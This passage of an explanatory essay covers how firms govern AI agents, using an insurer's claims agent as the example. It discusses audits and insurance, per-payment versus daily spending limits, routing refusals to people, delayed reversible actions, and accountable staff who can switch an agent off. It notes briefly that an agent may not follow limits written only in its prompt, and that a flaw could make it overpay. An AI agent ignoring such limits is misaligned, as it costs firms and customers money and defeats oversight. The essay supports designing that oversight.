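The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance with a published standard for agents. The standard calls for independent audits, repeated attempts to make the agent misbehave, and logs of its actions. If such cover became common, insurers could do more than regulators to improve records by charging firms with poor records higher premiums. At present, though, insurers have few past losses to base prices on, and firms can go uninsured.

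### Limits on an agent's authority

Firms have long limited what employees may decide. A claims handler might settle bills up to £1,000 and need a manager's signature above that. Firms now do much the same with agents, as the 46% and 22% in the British survey suggest. A handler can exceed her limit and face discipline later, whereas software can block an agent's payment before it goes out, provided the limit is built into the payment system. If the limit is only written in the prompt, the model might not follow it.

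A limit on each payment does not cap the total loss. Suppose an insurer's AI agent may pay up to £500 per claim and handles 200 claims a day. A flaw that makes it pay every claim in full could cost £100,000 a day without any payment exceeding the limit. A daily limit of £20,000 would cap the loss at that amount per day, and reaching it by ten in the morning would be a sign to the insurer that something was wrong.

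Spending limits on an AI agent protect the insurer's money, but not a customer whose claim the agent refuses. They may even hurt her, because an agent that can't make a large payment can still send a refusal. The insurer could protect her better by letting the agent pay small claims on its own and sending every proposed refusal to a person. It would then save less money by using the agent and would make a few payments it didn't owe.

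Making an action reversible often takes less work than approving it in advance. An insurer's AI agent could prepare letters during the day and the software could send them in the evening, so that an employee who noticed a strange pattern at noon could stop the whole batch. A delay of a few hours would be too long for a traveller whose hospital requires a payment guarantee before it will operate, so her claim should go straight to a person. The insurer could also keep a refused claim open for a month, so that a customer who sends in a doctor's letter doesn't have to start again.

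These limits do not adjust themselves when the agent changes, so someone has to be responsible for them. One of the American Banker articles proposes testing whether a bank can name the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes without having to telephone anyone. Many firms would fail this test. The article cites a 2026 report by the consulting firm Deloitte, in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature way of governing them. Deloitte sells advice on governance, and respondents' judgments of what counts as "mature" may not be reliable, but the gap is in line with what the British regulators found. The accountable person also needs the power to lower a limit or switch the agent off. Otherwise, they could be blamed for failures they had no power to prevent.

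### Better records as a reason to adopt

Agents can sometimes improve a firm's records. A firm whose claims handlers write notes like "spoke to medical team" and retire two years later might adopt an agent partly because it logs each step. Almost any automatic record would have helped the insurer in Mr K's case, which never sent the ombudsman its file.

Better evidence has helped a new technology spread before, in bond trading. Traders used to buy and sell many corporate bonds by telephone, which left little evidence of what other prices they could have got. From 2018, EU rules required firms to do more to show that they had sought the best result for their clients, which helped move bond trading onto electronic platforms that store the competing quotes.

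There is less evidence that firms choose AI agents for this reason. Hron and the people he quotes promise step-by-step records, but they describe them as a feature agents still need rather than one that has already won customers. The most common uses in the British and Cambridge surveys are those where firms mainly want to save staff time.

Better records also carry a legal risk for the firm that keeps them. A complete log would help the insurer prove that an exclusion applied, but it would also help a customer prove that the agent had ignored her doctor's letter. Customers could also use the insurer's own tests against it, much as the applicants suing Workday wanted to use that company's bias tests.

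Whether good records encourage a firm to adopt agents depends partly on who loses a dispute when the records are missing. A reliable log is worth money to an insurer that has to prove an exclusion applies, but a firm whose customers have to prove their own case can do well with an agent that records very little.
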